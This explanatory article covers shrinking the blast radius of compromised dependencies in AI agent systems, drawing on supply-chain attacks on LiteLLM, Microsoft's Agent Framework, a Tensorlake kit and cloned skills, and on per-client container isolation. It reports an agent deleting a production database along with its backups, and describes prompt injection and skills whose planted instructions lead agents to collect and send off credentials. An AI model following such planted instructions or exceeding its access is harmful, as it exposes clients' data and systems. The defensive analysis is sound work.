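# Limiting the damage when a dependency of an AI agent system is compromised: client isolation, replaceable components and vendor exit

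## What blast radius means for a team running AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser or another online service. Teams that run agents seldom write much of the underlying software. They rent the model from one company and the servers from another, and they assemble the rest from code and instructions that strangers publish on the internet. Anything the agent system needs that somebody else makes or runs is a dependency.

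An attacker can take over a dependency, or its provider can withdraw it. No team can rule out either event, but teams can limit how far the harm spreads. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything an attacker or a failure can reach from one compromised or lost component. Most ways of shrinking it come from ordinary systems engineering. A team can give each client a separate container, limit credentials and network traffic, control when new code comes in, keep components replaceable and rehearse leaving a vendor. The usual comparison is with a ship's bulkheads, the walls that keep a breach in the hull from flooding more than one compartment. AWS's guide *What is a cell-based architecture?* starts with this comparison.

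### An agency with 20 clients

A fictional agency with an ordinary stack runs agents for 20 small businesses. The agents answer customer email, correct stock records and write a monthly report. Each client has given the agency access to its mailbox, customer database and web shop, so the agency holds 60 client credentials as well as its own keys for the model vendor, code host and cloud account.

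The model is the top layer. Its vendor trains it, serves it and decides when to retire it, while the agency chooses which model to call and what text to send. The agency's calls pass through a model gateway, software that gives one interface to many model providers. The agency runs its own copy, but the gateway's maintainers write each release. The gateway also holds the agency's keys to every provider, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers have compromised one open-source gateway, LiteLLM.

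The next dependency is the agent framework, the software that runs the model in a loop, keeps state and calls the tools. An outside project maintains it, and everything the agents read or write passes through it. The gateway and the framework both use packages, which are code libraries from public registries such as npm and PyPI. The agency chose perhaps a dozen of these by name. Those depend on a few hundred more, maintained by people nobody at the agency has met.

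The agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors on ClawHub, the largest public marketplace, in March 2026. Of these, 44.3% contained executable code, which runs with the privileges of whoever installed it. Authors publish there without the lock files and automated checks that help mature package registries keep out versions with known flaws. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, traced the other skills, packages and outside services that 1.43 million skills depend on, and found that a reviewer who reads only a skill's own document can miss dangers in those dependencies.

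For access to outside systems the agency uses MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. They are dependencies like any other, except that, as Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, point out, no package manager governs how an application declares or trusts them. It matters where such a server runs. The agency can read the code of a local one and hold it at a fixed version. The operator of a remote one can change it at any hour, including the hour after the agency approved it, a difference that the engineers behind Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* think teams underrate. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

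All of this runs in containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's operating-system kernel but have their own view of files, network and resources. The agency builds them by extending a container image, a packaged file system that an outside publisher maintains. The containers run on a hosted platform, which consists of a cloud company's machines, storage and login system. That company sets the prices and terms and can close the account.

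The agency writes almost none of the parts in its system, but it chooses all of them. It also controls which files, keys and network addresses each part can touch and, in most layers, when a new version arrives.

### Reach, likelihood and time

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an agent's blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorize something new. The running process's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools determine the blast radius, along with any other service that will act on its behalf. Instructions do not shrink it, because an agent whose prompt forbids touching production data still has the same credentials.

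Jarmak's example is a practitioner's account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials gave access to both. The account relies on one person's word and involves no attacker, but any team can check its own system for the same defect by listing what each credential can access.

How far a compromise would reach is a separate matter from how likely it is. Anthropic's engineers split the risk of a deployment along this line. In their experience better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage grows as agents gain capability and access. Multiplying the two and adding up over all dependencies gives an expected loss:

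$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{d} p_d \cdot V(R_d)$$

Here $d$ runs over the dependencies, $p_d$ is the probability that somebody compromises $d$ within a chosen period, such as a year, $R_d$ is the set of things $d$ can reach, and $V$ is what those things are worth.

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, use a sum of this form to compare ways of issuing credentials among connected services. Their model excludes software supply-chain compromise and denial of service, so applying it to packages and vendors is an analogy. The arithmetic still applies, but they prove that the simple sum is an upper bound, because it counts a client twice when two dependencies can both reach it. Suppose 200 packages each have a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise and can each reach the same client's data. The sum gives an expected loss equal to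 the full value of that data. If the compromises are independent, the true figure is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63% of that value. The two figures nearly agree when there are only a few unlikely events.

Nobody knows $p_d$, the probability that dependency $d$ is compromised, and counts of known flaws are a bad substitute. Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the skills whose dependencies they could resolve relied on a version with a published vulnerability, yet an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. They also studied only honest mistakes, not deliberate malice. A team choosing between two designs often doesn't need $p_d$. If both designs use the same package, $p_d$ cancels, and the ratio of the expected losses is the ratio of what the package can reach in each design.

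Time enters as well. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, gives blast radius a spatial side, which containment limits, and a temporal side, which fast recovery limits. Taipale and Lainio fold time into the probabilities, which they set over a window such as the period a team needs to detect a theft or replace a key. For a rough estimate it is easier to split the value itself:

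$$V(R_d) = F_d + h_d \cdot t_d$$

$F_d$ is the harm done at once, $h_d$ is the further harm per hour, and $t_d$ is the number of hours until the team cuts off access. A thief with a mailbox key can read new mail until somebody revokes the key, so revoking it quickly prevents a lot of harm. Revoking access does not undo the theft of a customer database that has already been copied. The nine-second deletion was all $F_d$, and a fast response does little against that kind of harm. Only narrower access would have helped.

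Sharing a credential makes $t_d$ longer. Google's chapter on designing resilient systems describes web servers in several data centres that share one certificate. If it is stolen at one site, the operators must quickly replace it everywhere, even on servers the thief never touched. With a certificate per site, they can revoke the stolen one and keep serving from the other sites. If the agency uses one login for several clients' databases, revoking it stops work for all of them, so whoever is on call has a reason to wait until they are sure it has been compromised.

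### A dependency that turns malicious, and one that disappears

So far the harm has been theft or sabotage. The agency's work can also stop because a dependency becomes unavailable, even if nothing leaks. For example, a vendor may retire a model, a cloud company may suspend an account, or a maintainer may delete a package.

| Layer | If it turns malicious | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its output can misdirect every agent that calls it | Agents stop until another model can do the work |
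| Model gateway | It can copy prompts and provider keys | A hosted gateway cuts off every model at once; the agency's own copy runs on without fixes |
| Agent framework | It acts with all the access the agents have | The installed copy runs on without fixes |
| Packages | Their code runs inside the program that imports them | Running copies continue; new builds fail |
| Skills | Their scripts run with the agent's privileges and their text steers the model | Downloaded copies continue |
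| MCP servers | They receive what the agent sends and return text that the model reads | A remote server's function stops; a local one continues |
| Container image | Its code sits beneath everything in the container | New builds fail unless the agency kept a copy |
| Hosted platform | Its operator can reach what runs and rests there | Everything stops, perhaps with the data locked inside |

The items in the right-hand column are mostly either things the agency has a copy of or services it calls over a network. A copy fails slowly, as it misses fixes, so the agency has weeks to find a substitute, whereas a service can fail for everybody in the same minute.

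Isolation works mainly against malicious dependencies, because it limits what they can reach. It does little when a dependency disappears. If 20 clients run in separate containers but all call one model vendor, they will all stop when that vendor does. An exit plan, which is a written and rehearsed procedure for moving off a vendor within a stated time, shortens the stoppage but cannot recover stolen records.

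An agency that can replace its gateway in an hour can remove a compromised one the same day, and can also keep operating if the maintainer loses interest. The replacement has to differ from the original, because a second copy running the same poisoned release would also be compromised. Google's chapter explains that extra compartments protect against local failures, while a global failure calls for some compartments with different reliability and security properties. A standby vendor that already holds client data and live keys adds another dependency to the formula, with its own probability of compromise and its own reach. A standby with neither adds almost nothing to the sum, but takes longer to bring into service.

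### Why agents reach further than ordinary software

The blast radius of a compromised component depends on what the system it runs in can access, even if the component's own job is low-risk. A malicious library in a web shop gets the web shop's access, perhaps one database and one payment key. An agent that does office work for people needs access to much of what those people use. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), agents inside companies usually run with their creator's permissions, so an attacker who compromises the agent gains all of that person's access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, describes a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow,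 inherits the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's own identity.

Agents also run code that nobody has reviewed. The same six agencies warn that tools and agents can load new packages while they work, so a team's list of dependencies may be incomplete a day after it is drawn up. In an application that uses MCP servers, the model decides which tool to call, whereas in an ordinary program the developer's code decides which library function to call. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers and found that only 37.2% wait for a person's approval before a tool runs. Approval is also a weak safeguard, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted roughly 93% of its permission requests.

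Anyone who can write text that an agent will read may be able to give it orders, because a language model receives its instructions and its material as one stream of words, with no reliable boundary between them. This is called prompt injection. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. He advises them to assume the worst case, that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

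Skills and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply are also outside text, and the agent is meant to follow the instructions in them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. Browsers have gained defences against malicious scripts over many years: rules about which scripts may load, limits on what they can read, and checks that a script has not changed since the developer approved it. Agent systems cannot easily tell where an instruction came from, and they rely on the model's judgement to separate trusted from untrusted text, which works most of the time but not always.

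Li and colleagues had a live agent use 200 skills that their scanners had flagged, and planted hostile instructions in the content the agent was processing. The agent ran the planted command in 48.5% of cases, almost always in its own shell before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases. Because the sample came from flagged skills, the rate does not carry over to skills in general. The more useful finding is that the attack usually didn't involve the skill's code, so a team could vet that code line by line and still be compromised through the content the agent processes.

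*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent attacks, traces many of them to a lost boundary, such as the one between agent and tool or between decision and execution, which lets the failure spread to the next part of the system. In the formula, $R_d$ therefore has to include whatever a dependency can get the agent to do, as well as whatever the dependency's own code can access.

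### The agency's starting point

The agency began with the simplest setup that worked: one server, one container, one copy of the framework, one database for the agents' state and one configuration file holding every key. Only labels in the data separate the 20 clients.

If one of those few hundred packages ships a malicious release and the agency installs it, the package's code runs inside the framework's process and can open anything the framework can, including the configuration file. This exposes all 20 clients: their 60 credentials, the stored conversations, the agency's own keys and, through the client credentials, the clients' mailboxes, databases and shops. AWS's guide describes the same outcome for a conventional application without partitions, where one failure affects 100% of customers. If each client counts as one unit of value and the package has a 1% chance of being compromised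 in a year, the expected loss from this dependency is 0.2 clients a year, and the other dependencies add to that.

AWS's alternative is to run independent copies of the system, called cells. With ten cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. If each client had its own cell, holding only that client's keys, a poisoned email in one client's mailbox would reach one client instead of 20. Cells protect less well against the malicious package, because every cell contains it. If all 20 cells install the new release on the same morning, it reaches all 20 clients. Separate cells help in this case only if the agency updates a few at a time and notices the problem before updating the rest.

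## How a compromised dependency reaches an agent and its clients

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, the model gateway, on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware there comes in newly created packages, many with names that imitate popular ones, so it mainly catches people who mistype. The attackers published the LiteLLM releases under the project's real name, using its own credentials. A team that installed LiteLLM without specifying a version in the hours the malicious releases were available got one of them.

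### A security scanner with publishing rights

The attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws and that many projects run automatically before each release. The security company Trend Micro (2026) traces it to late February, when an intruder exploited a badly configured workflow and took an access token belonging to one of Trivy's automated accounts. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels in one Trivy repository to malicious code. Anyone who then requested one of those versions by its label got the attackers' code instead.

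LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that allowed the compromised scanner to lead to a compromised gateway. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that hold LiteLLM's container images.

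The scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline only had to read code and report flaws, but it also had access to credentials for publishing software that people install 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attackers then uploaded their releases directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the source code on GitHub stayed clean. A customer who read that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong, because PyPI was serving different code.

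### What the two releases collected

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The software blogger Willison (2026) explains how they differed in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8 the attackers added a file that Python runs automatically every time it starts. Once this version was installed, starting any Python program on the same installation triggered the theft, even if the program had nothing to do with language models.

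The code looked for credentials in environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), along with SSH keys for logging in to other machines, cloud keys, database passwords and the tokens that control Kubernetes, a system for running many containers. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also lists Git and Docker credentials, command histories, cryptocurrency keys and dotenv files, where developers often keep a program's secrets in plain text. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to an address chosen to look like one of LiteLLM's.

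At the agency, such a search would have found the single configuration file, and with it the 60 client credentials, within seconds. The malware copied keys but did not touch the mailboxes or shop databases, so much of the damage depended on what the thieves did next and how fast the owners replaced the keys. Some of the stolen keys can also be used for further attacks of the same type. PyPI's staff describe a cycle in which attackers search developers' machines for publishing tokens, use the tokens to poison more packages, and collect more tokens from the people who install those packages.

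### How frameworks brought LiteLLM in

Many affected teams may never have chosen LiteLLM themselves. The project's list of people at risk includes anyone whose other software, such as an agent framework or MCP server, installs it as a dependency. *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), by the security firm Integrity360, also counts as affected every organisation whose other software pulled in LiteLLM that day without pinning its version.

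LiteLLM's official container image was safe that day because it pins its dependencies to exact versions. The company's hosted service was also safe. This could have misled the agency if it ran its gateway from the official image while its agent framework separately installed LiteLLM from PyPI. The person on call might have checked the gateway, found a safe version and stopped looking, even though the agent framework's container held the poisoned copy, next to the configuration file. To find every poisoned copy, the agency would have had to search the installed packages on every machine, including the machines that build its images.

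### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the releases were live. LiteLLM's notice puts it at about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff repeat that figure. PyPI's staff counted 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report, and another 1 hour 12 minutes until they quarantined the package, which stops people installing it. They put the total at 2 hours 32 minutes.

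PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is more reliable than the 40-minute one, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and its download count fits the longer window. Users downloaded the two releases more than 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's normal rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, one would expect only about 68,000 installs of all its versions together in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that larger number, and PyPI likewise concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs named no version and took the newest one.

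InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of just over 40,000 downloads. Neither number is a count of victims, because a build server that reinstalls its packages on every run adds a download each time.

The disagreement affects how far a team searches its old logs. A team relying on the 40-minute figure would stop at about 11:20 UTC, while PyPI's timings, if they start from the 10:39 upload, run to about 13:11. A log-searching script on LiteLLM's page searches only up to 12:44 by default. The same page advises treating every install between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as suspect, which is the safest window to search.

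The stolen material stayed in circulation for months. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, as reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives a similar total and also mentions 434,000 software pipelines. A link to a domain doesn't prove a break-in, because the key may have expired or nobody may have tried it. The security firm CloudSEK says in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* (2026) that a registry can remove a package in minutes, but copied credentials remain useful for weeks or months unless their owners replace them.

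### From LiteLLM to Mercor and Meta

Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI labs, confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. The claims about how much data left its systems came from the attackers, who had reason to exaggerate because a larger data set would sell for more and make their threats more effective. Meta, one of Mercor's customers, paused its contracts with the company.

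The compromise of the LiteLLM gateway concerned Meta whether or not Meta had installed LiteLLM. A token stolen from the makers of a scanner led to the poisoning of the gateway, which in turn led to a data supplier that held work for several competing labs. Each lab then had to ask whether its own material had been within reach, and none could answer by inspecting its own computers.

The agency is in Mercor's position, with 20 small businesses as its customers. If it had installed one of the bad releases while running all its clients from one container and one configuration file, the thieves could have read every client's data. Even if the thieves wanted only the model vendor's keys, which are easy to resell, and never opened a mailbox, the agency would have trouble proving that. It would have to notify every client, replace all 60 credentials and expect some clients to stop work in the meantime.

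### LiteLLM again, in October

Seven months later attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and some of the protections that had worked in March failed. On 21 October 2026 they published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and could fetch and run further code. The project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release (LiteLLM, 2026).

LiteLLM first suspected a software flaw, as Help Net Security reported that week, but the project's later analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), traced the attack to a leaked key. On 27 May somebody on the project had committed the master key for one of its internal systems to a public repository. Colleagues noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked that one. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used it to enter the system and found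 a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave control of all the organisation's code. The attacker used that access to obtain two engineers' tokens. Releases had required approval from an account locked to one device, but earlier that week the team had started letting any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

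After March, the project set out to replace its permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones and to sign its releases so that customers could check where they came from. Those measures stop someone who has stolen a publishing password, but the October attacker controlled the accounts entitled to publish, so the signature on 1.107.0 was genuine.

PyPI served the release from 11:39 to about 13:20 UTC, and the container images stayed up until 14:20. The March attack had not affected the official image, but this time it contained the malware. So did the images under the labels "latest" and "main-stable", labels that always point to the newest build. A team that had concluded in March that the official image was the safe choice, and that followed one of those labels, would have installed the malware.

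The cloud-security firm Wiz used public download data to put the count at about 49,000. The security firm Socket estimates that LiteLLM gets 23 million downloads a week, which would mean about 230,000 in 101 minutes. On those figures, about a fifth of installs were of the newest version, compared with nearly half in March. The two counts come from different sources, so the drop may be partly an artefact, but a drop would be expected if more users had started pinning their versions.

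About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to find out which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. If an agency had learned of the release the next morning, the attackers would already have tried its keys before it could replace them. The malware also tried to read the gateway's own database of provider keys.

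### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, of the official PyPI package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that they used the same startup trick as LiteLLM 1.82.8 to begin stealing credentials as soon as Python started. The malicious versions also loaded the genuine framework, and agents kept working normally.

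The code copied settings whose names contained words such as "token" or "secret", both from its own process and from up to 300 others. On a server like the agency's, where everything runs together, that includes every program in the container. Cloud companies also let trusted machines request short-lived access tokens when they need them, which is safer than keeping a permanent password in a file. The malware sent such requests from inside the trusted machine. Nobody has confirmed that any of them succeeded, but replacing every stored password would not cancel tokens already issued or stop the machine from requesting more, so a team cleaning up also has to review what the machine is allowed to request.

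According to the timings in TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attackers, who still had publishing access, uploaded a second, which stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, roughly assuming that users fetched the package at its usual rate and always took the newest version. If that is near the truth, the attack reached about a thousandth as many installs as the LiteLLM attack in March, more because the package has fewer users than because the malware was different.

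Microsoft also made the source repository private while it investigated the incident, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reported that at the end of November the company still could not say when the repository would reopen. Teams could keep running version 1.26.0, the last clean release, but they could not read the current code or follow fixes in public.

### Tensorlake's development kit

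Tensorlake rents out sandboxes, isolated environments where customers can run AI agents and the code that agents write. Customers start the sandboxes with Tensorlake's development kit, a package they install from the npm registry. On 8 October 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the kit, 0.5.144.

The sandboxes were sound but made no difference, because the malicious code ran while the package was being installed, before anyone had started a sandbox, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm. Installation happens on a developer's laptop, an application server or a build machine, where a team keeps the keys for everything it deploys. The code took npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and the configuration files of AI development tools. Researchers identified it as a version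 of Shai-Hulud, a worm that looks up which packages a victim is allowed to publish and tries to release malicious versions of them. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) ties the release to an earlier series of attacks on npm packages.

Researchers spotted the release about 11 minutes after it appeared. The kit averages 12,000 downloads a week, so at that rate the release would have been downloaded roughly 13 times in those 11 minutes.

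The worm monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and if the owner revoked one, it could under some conditions erase the home directory on the infected machine. Revoking stolen keys at once is normally good advice, but in this case a team would have had to take the machine off the network and save its files first.

Suppose the agency had already given each of its 20 clients a separate container, and a developer installed this kit on a laptop that held the deployment keys for all of them. The worm would have had the keys to every container without entering any of them.

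### Skills that turned malicious later

The fourth route required no stolen credentials. The public registry skills.sh, run by the cloud company Vercel, lists skills that anyone may publish. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied popular skills under similar names, kept the copies harmless until they had gathered a good number of installs, and then added the malicious part.

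That part was mostly instructions for the agent to gather SSH keys, cloud and database credentials and environment files, bundle them with details of the machine, and send them off. The theft needs very little code, because the agent already has a shell and is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Anyone who read the skill on the day it was installed would have seen a harmless document.

One family of these skills showed more than 1.7 million installs when researchers at the security company Zenity found it. That number adds up the install counters of many skills and is not a count of victims. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an archived copy of the site shows the malicious skills on its trending list on 11 July 2026, and Zenity noticed them three weeks later, late on 1 August. On 20 July, the same attacker tried again with paperclip-ai,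 which defenders caught within the hour.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them. Removing a skill from a registry does not delete installed copies, which keep working until somebody deletes them by hand. At the agency, that means searching every agent's skill folder.

Automated checks have not closed this gap. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that a related campaign was still running on 26 November, when the security firm AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories carrying the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three independent security audits. The attackers had hidden their code beside a genuine, validly signed program that loads it, which may be why the audits did not detect it.

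### The routes compared at the agency

The registries caught all the poisoned packages within about two and a half hours. A cooldown, a rule that refuses any release younger than a set number of days, would have kept them out. It would have helped much less against the skills, which were public for three weeks and whose creators deliberately waited before adding the harmful part. The table also leaves out poisoned packages that nobody has noticed yet, so the true average detection time is probably longer than its figures suggest.

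The last column assumes that the agency uses one container for all 20 clients, as it does now, and that it installed the dependency while the bad version was available. Where separate containers would change the answer, the column gives that answer too.

| Route | When the bad code ran | What it could read | Time to detection | Clients exposed at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | 1.82.7: when a program loaded the gateway code. 1.82.8: whenever Python started | Environment variables, dotenv files, SSH keys, cloud and database credentials | First report after 1 h 19 min, quarantine after 2 h 32 min (PyPI); about 40 min in all (LiteLLM) | All 20 if the framework installed it; none through the official gateway image |
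| LiteLLM, 21 October | Whenever Python started | The same, plus browser logins and the gateway's stored provider keys | About 1 h 40 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min for the images | All 20, including through the official image if the agency followed a "latest" label |
| Microsoft agent-framework, 17 November | Whenever Python started | Settings of up to 300 processes, credential files, possibly newly issued cloud tokens | 31 min, then about 8 min for the second version | All 20; with separate containers, only those rebuilt in that time |
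| Tensorlake kit, 8 October | During installation, outside the sandbox | Files, browser data and publishing tokens on the installing machine | About 11 min | All 20 if that machine held the deployment keys, even with separate containers |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh, July | When an agent followed the skill's instructions | Whatever the agent could read | At least three weeks | All 20; with separate containers, only clients whose agents had the skill |

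## One container per client

Only labels in the data keep the agency's 20 clients apart. Stricter labels would be the easiest improvement, but they didn't stop leaks in a case described in *Why I build a multi-user OpenClaw Gateway*. The developer was using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that does ongoing jobs across a person's accounts, such as watching a mailbox and sending alerts. The developer had built a blood-pressure assistant, and other family members wanted one. The developer gave each person an identifier, kept their memory and storage under it, and told the model in the prompt to stay within the current user's scope. Context still crossed between users. Tightening the code and the prompt improved some ordinary cases, but the leaks continued.

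### Why labels inside one process fail

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, holds the connections to chat and email accounts, the settings and the credentials. (It is not a model gateway like LiteLLM.) Each conversation is a session with its own identifier, which the Gateway uses to work out where a message belongs and which history to load. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the identifier only routes messages and does not authorise anyone to read anything. Anybody who has logged in to a Gateway is trusted to operate all of it, and anybody who can message an agent shares its access to tools.

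The default settings follow from this. An agent that runs outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for its commands, can list, read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway. By default, a sandboxed agent can reach only sessions that descend from its own, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that sandboxing is off by default, so commands run directly on the Gateway's machine without approval. If the agency ran OpenClaw this way, a poisoned email to one client could tell the agent to search all 20 clients' conversations for the word "password".

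An operator can restrict agents to their own sessions and switch off messages between agents, but these settings govern only OpenClaw's own session tools. An agent with a shell on the same machine can open the stored transcripts directly, and a malicious package inside the Gateway process needs neither the tools nor a shell to read them. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports a similar limit on the shared sessions introduced in August. Session owners can decide who reads or joins a conversation, but OpenClaw's developers warn that these controls do not isolate tenants.

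The maintainers don't regard any of this as a flaw. When someone reports that agents can read one another's sessions, the maintainers close the report without action. Their audit tool lists the default as information unless it finds signs that people with different levels of trust share the Gateway. A team that puts several clients on one Gateway therefore can't expect a later release to separate them.

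OpenClaw never promised separation inside one Gateway, so its defaults are weak evidence about other frameworks. A framework that checked every request against the client's identity would do better against a client trying to see another client's data, but not against a malicious package, because the operating system gives all the code in a process the same permissions, however the data is labeled. *ADR-002* (2026), the decision record of an outside project that builds a multi-client layer on OpenClaw, considers both designs and chooses one Gateway per client. The project accepted a higher base cost and the extra work of combining statistics from many Gateways so that a failure would affect only one client.

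### Building a cell with OpenClaw's fleet tool

OpenClaw's maintainers provide a command-line tool, fleet, that runs a complete copy of OpenClaw, called a cell, for each client. For example, to create a cell for a bakery, the agency's operator types `openclaw fleet create bakery`, and fleet uses Docker or Podman to start a new container.

The client's name becomes part of a folder path on the host, so fleet accepts only lower-case letters, digits and internal hyphens. Without this rule, a name such as `../florist` could point the bakery's cell at the florist's files.

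The container runs its own Gateway process. Malicious code that loads into that process can read the bakery's sessions and credentials, but the process holds no other client's in memory. If it crashes, only the bakery's agents stop. The bakery's settings, logins, transcripts and working files sit in one folder on the host, and fleet makes that folder visible only to the bakery's container.

The key that encrypts the saved logins is kept in a separate folder, so somebody who backs up or shares only the state folder does not give away the key. This does not protect the logins from an attacker inside the cell, because the process there needs both the key and the state folder. Fleet's backup command also puts the state and the login secrets in one archive, so OpenClaw tells operators to store these archives as carefully as credentials.

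The operator then connects the bakery's mailbox and chat accounts inside the cell. Fleet has no shared inbox or message router, so no common component can deliver the bakery's mail to the florist's agent, and a stolen chat login exposes only one client's messages. Each cell also has its own access token, which opens only that cell's Gateway. The token is 32 random hexadecimal characters, and fleet prints it once.

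Fleet gives each cell its own network, so one container can't connect directly to another. The developer with the family assistants also moved to one container per user, but put them all on a single network. A hijacked container there could try to get into the others' Gateways, which only their tokens would protect. Fleet also publishes each Gateway's port only on the host's internal address, so nobody on the internet can reach it unless the operator sets up a proxy or tunnel.

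A cell can still connect to any outside address, so a hijacked agent in the bakery's cell could send the bakery's records to a stranger. Preventing this requires an egress allowlist, a list of the only destinations a container may contact.

OpenClaw's *Fleet* lists further settings, which limit what a hijacked process can do to the host and to its neighbours.

| Setting | Fleet's default | What it prevents |
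|---|---|---|
| Linux capabilities, the separate powers that make up an administrator's control of a machine | None | A hijacked process using those powers, for example to reconfigure the network |
| Gaining new privileges | Blocked | A process starting a program that would run with more rights than its own |
| Number of processes | 512 | A script that copies itself until the host can start nothing else |
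| Memory | 2 GB | One client's job taking the memory the others need |
| Processor time | The equivalent of 2 processors | One client's job slowing all the others |
| Docker's control socket | Never available in the cell | A process ordering Docker to start a new container with access to the whole host |
| Disk space | No limit unless the operator sets one | With a limit, a cell filling the disk with temporary files; the client's own state folder stays outside the limit |

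Twenty cells at these defaults could together use 40 GB of memory and 40 processors. The limits reserve nothing, so a smaller server can hold all 20 if they are rarely busy at once. If many are busy together, they compete for memory again even though none has exceeded its limit. The family developer set limits half as high as fleet's (1 GB of memory, one processor and 256 processes) and found the arrangement practical for 5 to 20 people.

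To update a cell, fleet downloads the new image, replaces the container and waits about a minute for the new Gateway to respond. If it does not, fleet restores the old container. This check catches a broken release but would miss a malicious one that works. For instance, the poisoned versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework ran agents normally while stealing credentials.

### Fleet is still experimental

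OpenClaw labels fleet experimental, and its maintainers may change the commands and protective settings in any release without a transition period. An agency could therefore lose a protection it relied on when it updates fleet. The `doctor` command checks every cell's hardening, limits, port and folder permissions and returns an error if any check fails, so the agency should run it after each update. Fleet manages containers on only one machine, and the maintainers have not tested it on Windows.

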